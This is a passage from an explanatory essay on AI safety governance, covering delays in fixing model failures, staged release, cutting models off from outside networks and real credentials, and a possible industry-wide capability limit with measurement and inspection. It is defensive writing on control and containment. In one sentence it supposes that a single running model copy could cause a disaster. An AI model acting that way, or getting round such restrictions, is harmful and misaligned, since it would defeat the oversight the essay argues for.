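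AI may also help people learn faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. AI could speed up safety research too, but research is only part of the delay in fixing a problem. If half of a seven-month delay is analysis and AI makes that analysis twice as fast, the delay falls only to about five months, because people still need time to notice the problem, agree on what it means and decide to act. Models also seem weaker at some of the judgement that safety work requires. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

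### Keeping failures small

Developers can reduce the number of failures before repair by releasing a new model to a few users first. Releasing it to 1 per cent of users cuts the failures a hundredfold if the developer finds the fault just as quickly. But a rare fault may not appear among so few users, which would delay its discovery.

Staged access also does not reduce the harm of a single failure. If one running copy of a model could cause a disaster, it is as dangerous on the first day of internal testing as after public release. Limiting that harm requires restricting what the model can reach, for example by blocking its access to outside networks and to passwords that work on real systems.

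Where restrictions might fail, developers could agree not to build systems above a certain level of capability until they have better evidence. This addresses the argument about critical tries because it keeps AI below the level at which a failure would be final. It would also give slow kinds of learning time to catch up. If only one developer stops, a less careful competitor may build such systems first, so the agreement would have to cover all the leading developers.

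They would also need a reliable way to measure capability. Cotra reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A limit of 24 hours would fall well inside that range, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model complied. To allow for a 2.3-fold error, developers would have to stop at a measured horizon of about 10 hours, more than four months earlier at the current pace.

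Outsiders would also have to be able to check the measurements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An agreement among those competitors would need inspectors who can see such evidence and report whether a developer is keeping to the limit without revealing how its models work.

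The hardest part is deciding where to set the limit. Developers cannot find the level at which failures become irreversible by trial and error, so they would have to estimate it from weaker systems and leave a safety margin.
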